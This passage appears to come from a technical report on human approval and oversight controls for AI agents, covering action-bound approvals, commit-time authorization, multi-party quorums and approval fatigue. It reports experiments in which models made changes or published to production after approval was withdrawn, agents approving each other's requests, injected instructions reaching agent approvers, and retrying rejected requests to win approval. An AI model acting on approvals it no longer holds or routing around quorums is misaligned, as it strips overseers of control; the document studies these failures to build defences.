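|---|---|---|
| Action | Type | Use a secret |
| | Target | The production database password |
| | Scope | The database, the script's hash and the schema version |
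| Binding | Redeemer | The broker |
| | Recipient | None, because the password stays with the broker |
| Validity | Expiry | Five minutes after the request |
| | Multiplicity | 1 |

Multiplicity is the number of times the broker may carry out the operation.

During setup, before any agent is involved, the broker encrypts its secrets with a storage key. The engineer's passkey produces a secret value, her device derives a wrapping key from it, and the broker uses the wrapping key to encrypt the storage key. The broker then erases the wrapping key, so a thief who copies its disk gets only encrypted data.

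An approval then works as follows.

1. The agent sends the operation, *o*, to the broker. The broker creates a random value, *r*, that works once and lasts a few minutes.
2. The engineer's device displays the operation. If she approves, a single passkey check does two things. It signs the challenge H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins values together, and it produces the secret value again so that her device can derive the wrapping key.
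3. Her device sends the operation, *r*, the signature and the wrapping key to the broker.
4. The broker marks *r* as used, even if a later check fails. It then checks the expiry time and the redeemer, recomputes the challenge from the operation it received, and verifies the signature.
5. The broker uses the wrapping key to recover the storage key, decrypts the password, runs the migration and returns only the result to the agent.

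The label in the challenge prevents a signature made for one purpose from being used for another. The third step requires end-to-end encryption between the engineer's device and the broker, because anyone who obtained both the wrapping key and the broker's stored data could decrypt the secrets. If a proxy in between decrypts the traffic, her device must encrypt the message with the broker's public key, after confirming that the key belongs to the broker.

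The engineer can approve several operations with one signature if her device shows her the full list. She can also set the multiplicity to unlimited, which Yu and colleagues suggest for low-risk, repetitive work such as reading an inbox. The broker then has to keep the wrapping key until the approval expires, so a thief who can read the broker's memory has much longer to find it.

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and argue that the protocol provides six of them by itself. The seventh is secrecy against an attacker who can read the broker's memory during an operation. Such an attacker could get more than the password in use, because the broker decrypts its whole store of secrets to retrieve one password. Yu and colleagues suggest running the broker in hardware that isolates its memory. Keeping the most important passwords in separate stores would also limit the loss.

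A lost passkey is a more ordinary danger. If it was the only one enrolled, nobody can open the secrets again.

The protocol's proofs are written by hand, and Yu and colleagues leave machine checking to later work. The proofs assume that the operation includes every detail that matters, that the engineer's device displays it faithfully, and that the agent can't influence the action after the approval. A migration can subtly violate these assumptions. Suppose a script deletes every payment flagged as a duplicate. If the agent changes the flags after the approval, the script still has the same hash but deletes different payments. The approved record would need to include the list of payments or a hash of it.

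In tests on one machine, a request through the protocol took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. Those tests used a software stand-in for the passkey and involved no person. In practice, most of the delay would be the time the engineer takes to read and approve the request.

### Microsoft's ADR 0030

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit applies a company's rules to agents while they run. In an earlier Microsoft example, an agent tries to delete the record of user 12345. The toolkit's policy engine compares each action with patterns configured by the company using it, and a classifier checks for dangerous goals that the patterns miss. When an action looks destructive, the engine can block it, send it to people for approval, or lower the agent's trust level. The example requires at least two approvals, with a 30-minute timeout.

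Requiring a number of approvals and setting a timeout does not by itself tie anyone's answer to user 12345. The toolkit's design for doing that is in ADR 0030, an architecture decision record (a short document that records a design choice). *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that the project accepted the record, titled "Use an action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol", on 13 September 2026.

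Under ADR 0030, the system puts the operation into a standard form, hashes it and ties a fresh approval to that hash. The approval works only once, and the system checks and consumes it in a single atomic step. For the migration, the hash would cover the database and the script. If the script changed, its hash would no longer match the approval, and a second attempt would fail because the approval had already been used. The protocol fails closed, so the migration would not run if the approval store were offline.

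Kodathala and colleagues name SUDP and ADR 0030 as the designs closest to their own. The main practical difference is that SUDP also changes how the broker stores its secrets. A company can add an approval check like ADR 0030's without re-encrypting its passwords, but the check protects the database only if nobody can use those passwords to bypass it.

### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, applies bound approvals to purchases made by agents. Its approvals, called mandates, are signed records of what the user has authorised. In the original version, a cart mandate covers particular goods at a particular price, and the user signs it when she is there to review the purchase. An intent mandate covers a purchase the agent will make later, within limits such as a maximum price. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and the card network that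 an agent took part.

The cart mandate is close to the European payment rule, but it covers the goods as well as the amount and the payee. The intent mandate is a bounded grant, an approval that covers actions within stated limits, so the user does not see the exact purchase before it happens.

### Approvals that go stale

An approval can match an action exactly and still be out of date. Suppose the engineer approves the migration at two o'clock. Ten minutes later, a colleague changes the payments table, or the company freezes all changes to production. The script is the same and the signature is valid, but the engineer approved it based on facts that are no longer true.

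Santos-Grueiro searched security advisories for such failures and found 17, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, nothing had changed between the approval and the action, but the approval didn't cover what ran. Some approvals left out the command's arguments, and others didn't specify the folder or the machine. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script or the company's policy.

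Hashing every argument would address most of the 12 scope failures, but if an approval can remain valid after the facts behind it change, the system also needs to check current conditions. Most of the fixes check one missing fact when the action runs. The sample is a poor guide to how common each kind of failure is, since 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro excluded four more as debatable.

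Common agent frameworks leave the second check to the developer. Santos-Grueiro found that the approval components of LangChain and OpenHands run an approved call without rechecking the approval policy or anything outside the agent.

### Five kinds of evidence

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. The service that makes a change permanent must confirm, at that moment, that the change is still authorised. It looks for five kinds of evidence:

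| Evidence | For the migration | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The engineer's approval | It is still in force and names this exact action |
| Premise | The table is at schema version 41 | The current version is the same |
| Dependency | The backup has finished | The step is complete |
| Binding | The database and the script's hash | The request matches the approved action |
| Eligibility | The session for ticket 4821 | Nobody has cancelled or replaced it |

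Every policy must require a grant and a binding, while the other three depend on the action.

The evidence must all belong to one justification. Suppose the engineer approves the migration at schema version 41, and a colleague then changes the table, which moves it to version 42. The engineer approves version 42 too, but withdraws that approval when she notices a problem. Her first approval remains in force. A program that checks each kind of evidence separately would find an approval in force, from version 41, and a premise that matches the table, from version 42. Both are genuine and current, but no approval in force covers version 42.

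Commit-time authorization prevents this by labelling each item with the justification it was issued for and rejecting any mix of items from different justifications. But an outdated justification doesn't block a valid one. If the engineer's manager has separately approved the migration at version 42, the migration can go ahead on that approval.

Santos-Grueiro's program CommitGate gathers the evidence and selects a complete justification. This selection is provisional because an approval could be withdrawn a moment later, so the database service checks again in the same transaction as the change.

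### When two services hold the evidence

That last check is simple if one service holds both the approvals and the payments table. But the approvals are often in a separate system, where a transaction in the payments database can't stop someone from withdrawing one.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a reservation. The approval service confirms that the approval is in force and issues a short-lived permit for the exact action. The permit includes the table and policy versions, an expiry time and a nonce. The database service verifies the permit and uses it up in the same transaction as the change.

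The permit remains valid until it expires, even if the engineer withdraws her approval. If the permit lasts *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time, the change can happen no later than *τ* + 2*ε* after the approval service issues the permit. With a ten-second permit and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that limit is 10.002 seconds. A company that needs withdrawals to take effect immediately has to make the two services coordinate on every change.

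Santos-Grueiro compared reservations with simpler checks in 300 runs, using separate approval and ticket services. Checking only the ticket's version let through changes whose approval had been withdrawn, because the ticket itself hadn't changed. Rereading both services before the change caught withdrawals made before the reading but missed those made just after it. Reservations stopped the changes in both cases. In all of these runs, the withdrawal came before the permit was issued, so the experiment didn't test the period in which a permit outlives its approval.

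A very short-lived permit can expire before anyone uses it. When one client program handled 16 requests at once, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds. With a separate process for each request, more than 95% did, as long as the requests changed different records. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because its change advanced the record's version and the other permits were valid only for the old one.

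### How agents respond when an approval changes

Santos-Grueiro tested whether an agent that knows the rules would stop by itself when it loses approval, using five models on 18 small tasks, such as updating a ticket. The instructions permitted a change only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The agent got no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

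Each model had 36 runs per condition without any enforcement by the service. The table gives the number of runs in which the model completed the task with an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

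Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider's safety filter refused the other runs.

In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent had no tool that could have revealed the change, so the figures partly reflect bad luck. In the other 14, it could have found out by rereading the record, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised change in 8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

A notice worked very well for the stronger models, which then mostly left the task undone or found an authorised way to finish it. It worked less well for Qwen, largely because it often sent the change together with its preparations, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12.

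The tasks were synthetic and each ran once per condition, so the exact figures may not carry over to real work. Still, the difference between 30 and 0 is too large to be due to chance, and a notice is easy to send. The notice can't replace the service's own check, because an approval may disappear after the last thing the agent reads.

A benchmark can score a task as successful even when the agent acted after its approval was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro added approvals to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents, and withdrew each approval just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models still completed every task, and τ-bench gave them full scores because it checks only the final state of the database.

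An agent can continue its work after a change is refused. In a set of coding tasks, the agents prepared a bug fix and then lost permission to publish it to production. Without a check on the approval, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published to production in all 12 runs, and their code passed its tests. With the check, they never published to production, and in 11 of the 12 runs they published to a separately approved test system instead, as their instructions allowed.

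### The added delay and the assumptions behind the proofs

CommitGate's selection step added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to a typical request, compared with a simpler program that applied the same policy. The full process, including the permit and the database write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

Santos-Grueiro also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a model of the design. The main result is that every change the service makes has one complete justification at the moment it takes effect. It depends on several assumptions:

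- every protected change goes through the service
- the final check and the change are indivisible
- the policy lists every fact that matters
- the systems that issue evidence are honest and never reuse a justification's identifier
- for reservations, the services' clocks agree within a known margin.

The proofs don't cover crash recovery or whether the working code matches the model. The two prototypes that used reservations also didn't meet the assumption about honest evidence, because neither took the table's version from the approval service's own record as the model requires. For those prototypes, the proof doesn't guarantee that someone gave the approval at the current version.

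Outside evidence on Santos-Grueiro's design is thin and disputed. The paper on a competing design, BSC-R, reports that a reimplementation of his approach allowed invalid changes in about 45% of its tests. He replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and final service, so the figure may reflect that version more than the design itself.

A policy can also make an approval depend on too much. In the LangChain tests, an approval depended on the version of the whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent had never read cancelled it. Each model had three or four changes refused for this reason. Approval for the billing migration should therefore depend on the table's schema version. If it depended on a version number that rose with every new payment, the engineer's approval would be stale almost immediately.

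## Requiring several approvers

Suppose a retention rule requires the company to delete production backups more than a year old. The billing session isn't allowed to touch backups, so the company starts a separate session for an agent to find the expired ones and propose a list to delete. If the list also includes last night's backup and a tired engineer signs it, the broker will delete that backup too.

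With a 2-of-3 quorum, any two of three named people can approve the deletion, but none of them can approve it alone.

### Separation of duties and dual authorization

The idea comes from accounting, where the clerk who enters an invoice should not also sign the cheque. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it as control AC-5, separation of duties, in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). According to Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, which reproduces the text, an organisation must identify the duties that need different people and set those people's access rights to match. For example, the people who administer access control should not also administer the audit records.

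Control AC-3(2), dual authorization, requires two authorised people to approve each covered command before the system runs it. The organisation chooses which commands are covered. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, another copy of the NIST text, adds that organisations should consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public safety requires an immediate response.

The billing company needs both controls. AC-5 keeps the agent's engineer from running the backup system, but doesn't stop the backup administrator from deleting the wrong files. NIST's *CP-9(7) Dual Authorization For Deletion Or Destruction*, as listed on myctrl.tools, covers that case by requiring two people to delete backups. Both must have the skill to judge whether the deletion follows the organisation's policies. A finance director who can't read a backup inventory could sign the approval but couldn't make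 that judgement.

Two approvers can still collude. The Missouri Office of Administration's *CC Separation of Duties* makes the usual argument that this is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. The NIST text also suggests rotating approval duties so that the same pair does not approve everything.

### Who can override the count

In most products, software records and counts the votes. *Multi-party approval with JIT Access 1.2* (2023) describes a typical case, in which Alice asks Bob to approve a cloud role. The application creates a token naming both of them and signs it with its own service account. The token is therefore evidence that the application asked Bob, but not that he agreed.

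An administrator of such a workflow quorum may be able to edit the votes, lower the threshold or vote as someone else. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), administrators of the identity service could reset an approver's credentials, sign in as that person and vote. AWS closed this route in February 2026 by emailing each approver a six-digit code, which they must enter within ten minutes to complete a vote (AWS, 2026). In May, it announced the same check for votes on its isolated backup vaults (AWS, 2026). The check works only if the administrator can't read the approver's email, and an agent that manages an approver's inbox could also read the code.

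Software can also lose votes by accident. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built an approval system whose log lost 9.7% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.3% when eight did. A file lock ended the losses. A lost rejection could let a deletion through, which is worse than the delay caused by a lost approval.

The broker can check a passkey signature from each approver instead of relying on a vote table. An administrator then can't forge a vote, but could still replace the list of approvers' public keys or the program that checks the signatures.

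Cryptography can also make the key itself depend on several people. In secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, a program splits a key into n shares, and any k of them restore it. For a 2-of-3 split, the program makes the key the starting height of a straight line, picks a random slope, and gives each person one point on the line. With a key of 7 and a slope of 3, and keeping only remainders after division by 11, the line is

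*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11)

The shares are *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 5. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key from 0 to 10 there is a line through that point. Real systems use very large numbers, and for a larger k they replace the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1.

No setting lets an administrator recover the key from fewer than k shares. But once k people combine their shares, the machine that combines them has the whole key and can use it for anything. Whoever created the key may also have kept a copy. The threshold matters more than the method's name. For example, a sample status report from HashiCorp, which makes the credential store Vault, lists the type as "shamir" but has only one share and a threshold of one.

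Threshold signatures avoid assembling the key. In the simplest case, two people hold *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the full key is their sum. A Schnorr signature, a common type, contains the number *s* = *r* + *cx*, where *x* is the key, *r* is a fresh random number and *c* is a hash of the message and some public values. Each person computes a part with their own share and random number, and the parts add up:

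(*r*₁ + *cx*₁) + (*r*₂ + *cx*₂) = (*r*₁ + *r*₂) + *c*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

The total is an ordinary signature under the full key, which neither person ever held. Since *c* depends on the message, parts made for one list of backups can't authorise another list. For k-of-n approval, the participants hold Shamir shares and multiply their parts by suitable weights before adding them. Practical schemes such as FROST, defined in RFC 9591, also protect against dishonest participants.

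| Kind of quorum | What one administrator may be able to do alone |
|---|---|
| Software counts votes | Change the votes, the threshold or an approver's login |
| Software checks each approver's signature | Replace the list of public keys or the checking program |
| Secret sharing | Use a copy kept from the set-up, or misuse the key after k people combine it |
| Threshold signature | Change the service so that it no longer demands the signature |

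Cryptography protects the backups from deletion only if deletion requires the key. If the company splits the key that encrypts the backups, a group of fewer than k people can't read them, but anyone with write access to the storage can still delete them. A threshold signature would help if the storage service required one for every deletion, but storage services generally accept ordinary credentials.

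The practical choice is for the broker to hold the only routine credential that can delete backups, and to release it as follows.

1. The agent proposes a list. The broker looks up each backup's identifier and creation date, and refuses the list if any backup is less than a year old.
2. The broker hashes the full record and sends the same record to all three approvers.
3. Each approver reads it on their own device and signs an approval or a refusal with a passkey.
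4. The broker checks that two different people have signed approvals of the same hash.
5. It marks both approvals as used, deletes the listed backups and logs the result.

Anyone who administers the broker or the cloud account can still bypass the requirement for several approvers. Different people should therefore administer the two, and neither administrator should be able to alter the audit log.

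### What current products do

AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes teams in which M of N approvers must agree. A team has 3 to 20 members, and AWS requires at least two approvals. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, approvers can see the requester's identity and comments, the operation and the account. As soon as enough of them approve, AWS runs the operation with the requester's permissions. A request expires after 24 hours, and AWS treats a missing response as a rejection.

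AWS checks the requester's ordinary permissions when the request arrives and again on approval. If an agent makes the request under its own identity, it must already have permission for the operation, and the quorum is the only remaining barrier. Having the broker make the request is safer because the agent then doesn't need that permission.

AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists the operations this feature covers, including opening access to an isolated backup vault and importing a root certificate for payment keys. Deleting a backup is not on the list, so the company has to enforce the quorum for deleting its old backups in its own broker.

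Vault's control groups can require approval for requests to any path in the credential store. In HashiCorp's *Use control groups for authorization*, a user who requests a protected secret receives a temporary token, which they can exchange for the secret once the approvers authorise the request. One sample policy requires approval from two members of "managers" or "leads" and one member of "superusers". Two people can be enough to meet it, because an approval from someone who is both a manager and a superuser counts towards both requirements.

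Google uses multi-party authorization internally and prefers to apply it to narrow actions, such as a specific change, rather than to membership of a powerful group, because approvers can't know what a new member will do. Google also warns that all the approvers may use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several. It therefore has the requester confirm very risky operations on a hardened phone, in addition to getting a second person's approval.

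Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* describes a simpler version for customers, in which a second administrator approves changes to settings such as two-step verification. The approver sees the old and new values, and the request expires after three days. Changes made through Google's public APIs have separate controls. Agents often use these APIs, so a company that protects only the administrators' web pages could leave agents' requests unprotected.

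Under the database company Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the requester must submit exactly the same command again within three days of approval, because Snowflake does not run it for them. This gives the requester a last chance to reconsider, but in those three days one of the old backups might become the only undamaged copy. For the deletion, it is better for the broker to act on the second approval, after rechecking the facts behind it.

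The AWS and HashiCorp guides do not mention AI agents. Snowflake's approval system is more relevant to them, because it bars service accounts from approving and can require a quorum for changes to the guardrails on Snowflake's AI features. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit covers agents most directly, with an example that requires two approvals before an agent deletes a user's record. The other products can still restrict an agent that makes requests with an ordinary credential, but their rules about who may approve are written for human requesters.

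### Who counts towards the quorum

"Two approvals" can mean one or two people besides the requester. Snowflake requires two approvals by default and counts the requester's own if they are a listed approver. North Pole Security automatically counts the requester as the first approver. In both cases, one other person is enough. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, bars people from approving their own requests, and no setting can override this (*Policies, approvals, and governance*). OpenBao, an open-source relative of Vault, has a setting that controls whether requesters can approve their own requests.

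Snowflake also allows a minimum of one approval. When the requester's own vote counts, a person could apparently approve their own request alone. Snowflake recommends at least two approvals for every rule. *CREATE MULTI PARTY APPROVAL POLICY* includes a stricter example that requires three approvals and excludes the requester.

Excluding the requester is harder when an agent makes the request. The software may record the agent or the broker as the requester, so the engineer who started the session could approve what is effectively her own request. The broker should also exclude her and anyone else who instructed the agent during the session.

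### Errors, availability and waiting

A quorum helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose each approver passes a bad request 10% of the time, independently of the others. Under 2-of-2, both must be wrong, which happens 0.1² = 1% of the time. Under 2-of-3, the request passes if at least two of the three are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The 2-of-3 rule is weaker than 2-of-2 because a careless pair can form in three ways.

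In practice, the approvers read the same description of the request. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the description is misleading enough to persuade all of them. The 2-of-3 rule then passes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 = 7.7% of bad requests. Requiring more approvals cannot bring this below 5%. Requiring all three to agree lowers it to 5.1%, while keeping 2-of-3 and cutting the chance of such a description to 1% lowers it to 3.8%. Improving the approval page therefore helps more here than requiring another approval.

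The number of people who must approve and the number eligible to do so also affect how quickly a request can be approved. If each person has an independent 80% chance of being reachable in time, a sole approver is available 80% of the time. Both members of a pair are available 64% of the time, and at least two of three people are available 89.6% of the time.

Suppose response times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 minutes, and the broker asks all n approvers at once. The first answer arrives after 5/n minutes on average, the next takes another 5/(n − 1), and so on. The mean wait for two answers from three approvers is 5 × (1/3 + 1/2), or about 4.2 minutes.

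| Rule | Bad requests passed, independent errors | With a 5% chance of a misleading description | Decision possible in time | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 14.5% | 80% | 5 min |
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 6.0% | 64% | 7.5 min |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 7.7% | 89.6% | 4.2 min |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 94.2% | 3.9 min |

The last column assumes that every approver eventually answers. If each approver is unreachable 20% of the time, a 2-of-3 decision takes 5.6 minutes on average when at least two can be reached. Asking approvers one after another is slower, and a 2-of-2 decision would take 10 minutes that way.

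The 3-of-5 rule seems to do best in the table, but it interrupts five people for each request, and all the figures rest on made-up inputs. The most doubtful assumption is that people stay equally careful in a larger group. If each of the three approvers expects the other two to check the list, and their error rate doubles to 20% as a result, 2-of-3 passes 10.4% of bad requests, slightly more than one careful approver would.

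At Snowflake and Kraken, a single rejection ends the request. With this veto, a bad request under 2-of-3 approval passes only if the first two people to answer both approve it, which lowers its chance of passing from 2.8% to 1%. If each approver also wrongly rejects 5% of good requests, the veto reduces the share of good requests that pass from 99.3% to 90.3%. That is acceptable for deleting old backups, because a wrongly refused deletion can wait until next week.

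### Can agents count as approvers?

The company could reduce the waiting by letting other agents vote. Jing cites Microsoft guidance that recommends separate agents where compliance rules divide responsibilities, such as one to prepare a financial transaction and another to validate it. The main objection, which Jing quotes from an industry analysis, is that agents can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another, which a person can't do.

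The independence test for second factors also applies to approvers. The test is whether an attacker who controls the backup agent can also obtain the other vote. The attacker can do so if the backup agent can start a sub-agent that is allowed to vote. If the second agent belongs to another team, the attacker can still inject an instruction through the request's explanation or a ticket that both agents read. Using a different model for the second agent may make it less likely to follow the instruction, but doesn't stop the instruction from reaching it.

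Agents can also make the same mistake without an attacker. If two approvers each pass bad requests with probability *p*, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both pass a bad request with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 10%, this gives 1% when the errors are independent, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5 and 10% when ρ is 1. Two copies of one model that receive the same prompt and record may be close to ρ = 1, where the second vote adds nothing.

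Jing's experiments give some idea of how different models would vote. Three models were told to seek approval before any dangerous action, then decided five times whether to run each of 150 commands. Of these commands, 59 were dangerous but disguised, for example with an unusual spelling of a protected folder's path. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of the 59, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56, and GPT-6 Astra all of them.

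These totals give a rough estimate of how a panel of the three models would have done. If two of the three had to approve a command, the panel would block it only when at least two models stopped it. GPT-6 Astra stopped none and DeepSeek stopped three, so the panel would have blocked at most three of the 59. If all three had to approve, it would have blocked at most nine.

The calculation puts the models at a disadvantage because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that a lone agent would grant its own request. A panel that sent such cases to a person would do better. The models were also deciding whether to act, without the kind of approval page a reviewer would see. Even so, the results don't support treating three different models as three independent approvers.

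The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, all five answers to a command agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. An agent could exploit this by repeating a rejected request. If a model approves a bad request 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one approval.

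Fixed rules did much better than the models' judgment. Jing's full system, which checks each command with ordinary software and runs it in a sandbox, let through 7.7% of 117 disguised attacks, compared with 30.8% without the sandbox and 98.3% with no checks at all. It also blocked 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The broker should enforce these rules on every request, whatever the approvers decide.

An agent can still be useful as a reviewer that can object but not approve. It could compare the list of backups with the retention rule and stop the deletion if the list conflicts with the rule. An attacker who takes over this reviewer can delay deletions but cannot vote for them.

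Snowflake bars service accounts from the quorum and requires approvers to have enrolled a second factor, but an agent that runs under a person's identity could still vote through that person's signed-in session. To keep agents out of the quorum, each vote should require a fresh signature from a passkey that no agent can use.

### Choosing the approvers

For the backups, the three approvers could be a database administrator, the person responsible for records retention and a security engineer, who would probably notice different mistakes. But if any two of them can approve a request, it can go through without the database administrator, who may be the only one able to recognise that a backup is still in use.

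The company can instead require one approval from the database team and one from the security team. If each team has two eligible people, a decision is possible 92.2% of the time, and the mean wait is 3.75 minutes. Under the same assumptions as before, this rule passes 3.6% of bad requests, since one careless person in each team is enough. That is slightly worse than the calculated rate for 2-of-3, but the guaranteed expertise may lower the error rate. Infisical, which sells credential management software, supports sequential approval steps, each with its own approvers. If the company asks the teams in turn, the second team doesn't have to review requests that the first refuses, but the two waits add up.

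The requester shouldn't choose who decides. In one version of just-in-time access that Google Cloud describes, users eligible for the same role can approve each other's requests, and the requester picks a colleague to ask. That is convenient among trusted engineers, but a hijacked agent could keep asking the most lenient approver. The broker should notify all eligible approvers itself.

Approvers also need to be free to refuse. Google points out that an engineer may hesitate to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. Google suggests letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterwards, or having someone independently audit some of the approvals. If the engineer who started the backup session manages two of the three approvers, the company should replace at least one of them.

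### Changing the quorum itself

An attacker who can't obtain two approvals may try to reduce the threshold to one or add an accomplice to the list of approvers. Changing the threshold or the list should therefore require at least as many approvals as the action they protect.

Once every invited member has joined an AWS approval team, changing its members or threshold requires the team's own approval. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* also requires the team's approval to detach it from a vault. It recommends keeping the team in a separate AWS organisation, so that someone who takes over the main one doesn't gain control of the approvers' accounts.

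Snowflake requires every policy to include a rule that protects the policy itself. The rule also covers changes to single sign-on, because anyone who controls sign-on can impersonate an approver. Resetting an approver's password or changing their email address needs approval too. By contrast, Google tells its customers that a super administrator can switch the whole feature off, and doesn't mention a second approval.

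When an approval rule changes, Snowflake automatically checks pending requests against the new rule, so a lower threshold might release a request that was one vote short. The approvers should see which requests are waiting before they approve a new threshold. In the company's own broker, it is simpler to cancel pending requests and make the agent submit them again.

When changes to the list of approvers also need quorum approval, losing an approver can lock the owners out. One of Snowflake's sample policies names two administrators and leaves the minimum number of approvals at its default of two. If one administrator leaves, the other can't approve a replacement alone, and the company has to use emergency access. Snowflake advises reviewing the list of approvers every quarter. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) announced test requests that show which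 approvers no longer respond.

The 2-of-3 rule for the backups still works after one approver leaves, but both remaining approvers must then approve each request, and the chance of a timely decision falls from 89.6% to 64%. A second departure would block every deletion and every change to the list of approvers, so the remaining two should approve a replacement as soon as the first person leaves.

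## Balancing friction, delay and scope

A company can wait a few minutes for two people to approve deleting old backups, because it rarely deletes them. An agent that fixes billing bugs calls its tools all day, so the company has to decide which calls are worth interrupting someone for.

### Machine delay and human delay

Automatic checks add little delay. On a laptop, Kodathala and colleagues' approval gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to handle a call that needed approval and another 3.4 to verify the passkey signature, excluding network delay and the person's response time. The broker in He and Yu's paper, which also had to contact AWS, added 137 milliseconds to a firewall change. At that rate, checking 1,200 calls would take less than three minutes.

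A person who takes 15 seconds to read and answer a prompt is about 4,000 times slower than the gateway. The agent usually waits longer than 15 seconds, because the person has to notice the prompt first. This wait delays the task, and reading the prompt also takes up the person's attention.

Suppose the company's engineers run 40 agent sessions a day with 30 tool calls each. Each prompt takes 15 seconds to read and answer, but the answer takes five minutes on average to arrive.

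| When the agent asks | Prompts a day | Reading time | Waiting time, all sessions | What no person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before every call | 1,200 | 5 hours | 100 hours | Nothing |
| Once, at the start of each session | 40 | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | Everything after the start |
| Before the riskiest 2% of calls | 24 | 6 minutes | 2 hours | Calls that the company rated as safe |

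Asking once per session saves most of the approval time, but one approval then covers all 30 calls, including any that the agent makes after reading an injected instruction. Asking only before the riskiest 2% of calls takes even less time, and the person sees the actual command. But if the company rates a dangerous call as safe, nobody sees it. Help Net Security reports that 1Password sells a version of this, in which low-risk requests are approved automatically under a policy and the others go to a reviewer through a tool such as Slack.

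A scope that is too narrow also causes interruptions. If permissions were missing as often as with Noyan's small model, agents in about eight of the 40 sessions would have to request more access, and they would wait 42 minutes in total if each made one request. With Claude Haiku 4.5, permissions would be missing less often and the wait would fall to 22 minutes, but its broader grants would leave about eight more sessions a day with permissions they didn't need. Saving 20 minutes this way is reasonable if the extra permissions only allow reading code, but not if they include the payments table.

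### When to renew automatically

A two-hour task needs eight 15-minute tokens. If the broker issues them automatically, and each takes the 47 milliseconds He and Yu measured for an AWS credential, the total delay is less than half a second. If the agent has to wait five minutes for a person to approve each token, it loses 40 minutes.

The runtime could request each new token five minutes before the old one expires, which would remove every wait except the first. The engineer would still get eight prompts, though, and the last seven would repeat the first. A two-hour token would need only one prompt, but a copy stolen at a random moment would work for an hour on average instead of 7.5 minutes. Automatic renewal lets the company keep the short lifetime and prompt the engineer only once.

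Renewal should therefore be automatic as long as the agent stays within what the engineer approved. Before each renewal, the broker should check that:

- the new credential permits no more than the old one
- the ticket is still open and the session hasn't reached its approved end time
- the engineer still has the rights that she lent to the agent
- no cumulative limit has run out.

The end time is essential, because a credential that can renew itself forever is standing access.

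The broker should prompt the engineer when the agent needs something she hasn't approved, such as another resource, a new kind of operation, a higher spending limit or more time. For example, if the agent finds in the logs that the double charges come from a different service, it needs her approval before it can read that service's code.

If the user approved the task's stages at the start, the agent can move to the next one without prompting her. She still has to complete step-up authentication for the production migration, because the script didn't exist when the session began.

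### How people respond to repeated prompts

Approvers probably read the last prompt of the day less carefully than the first, because their attention declines as requests accumulate. The figures for reading time do not account for this decline, known as approval fatigue.

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code used to ask for permission before most commands by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. The company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the figure at 93%.

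If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful reader will approve 97% of commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore tested attention directly, with 1,053 paid testers whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command.

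People refused about 17% of prompts early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop could come from a change in who is answering, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

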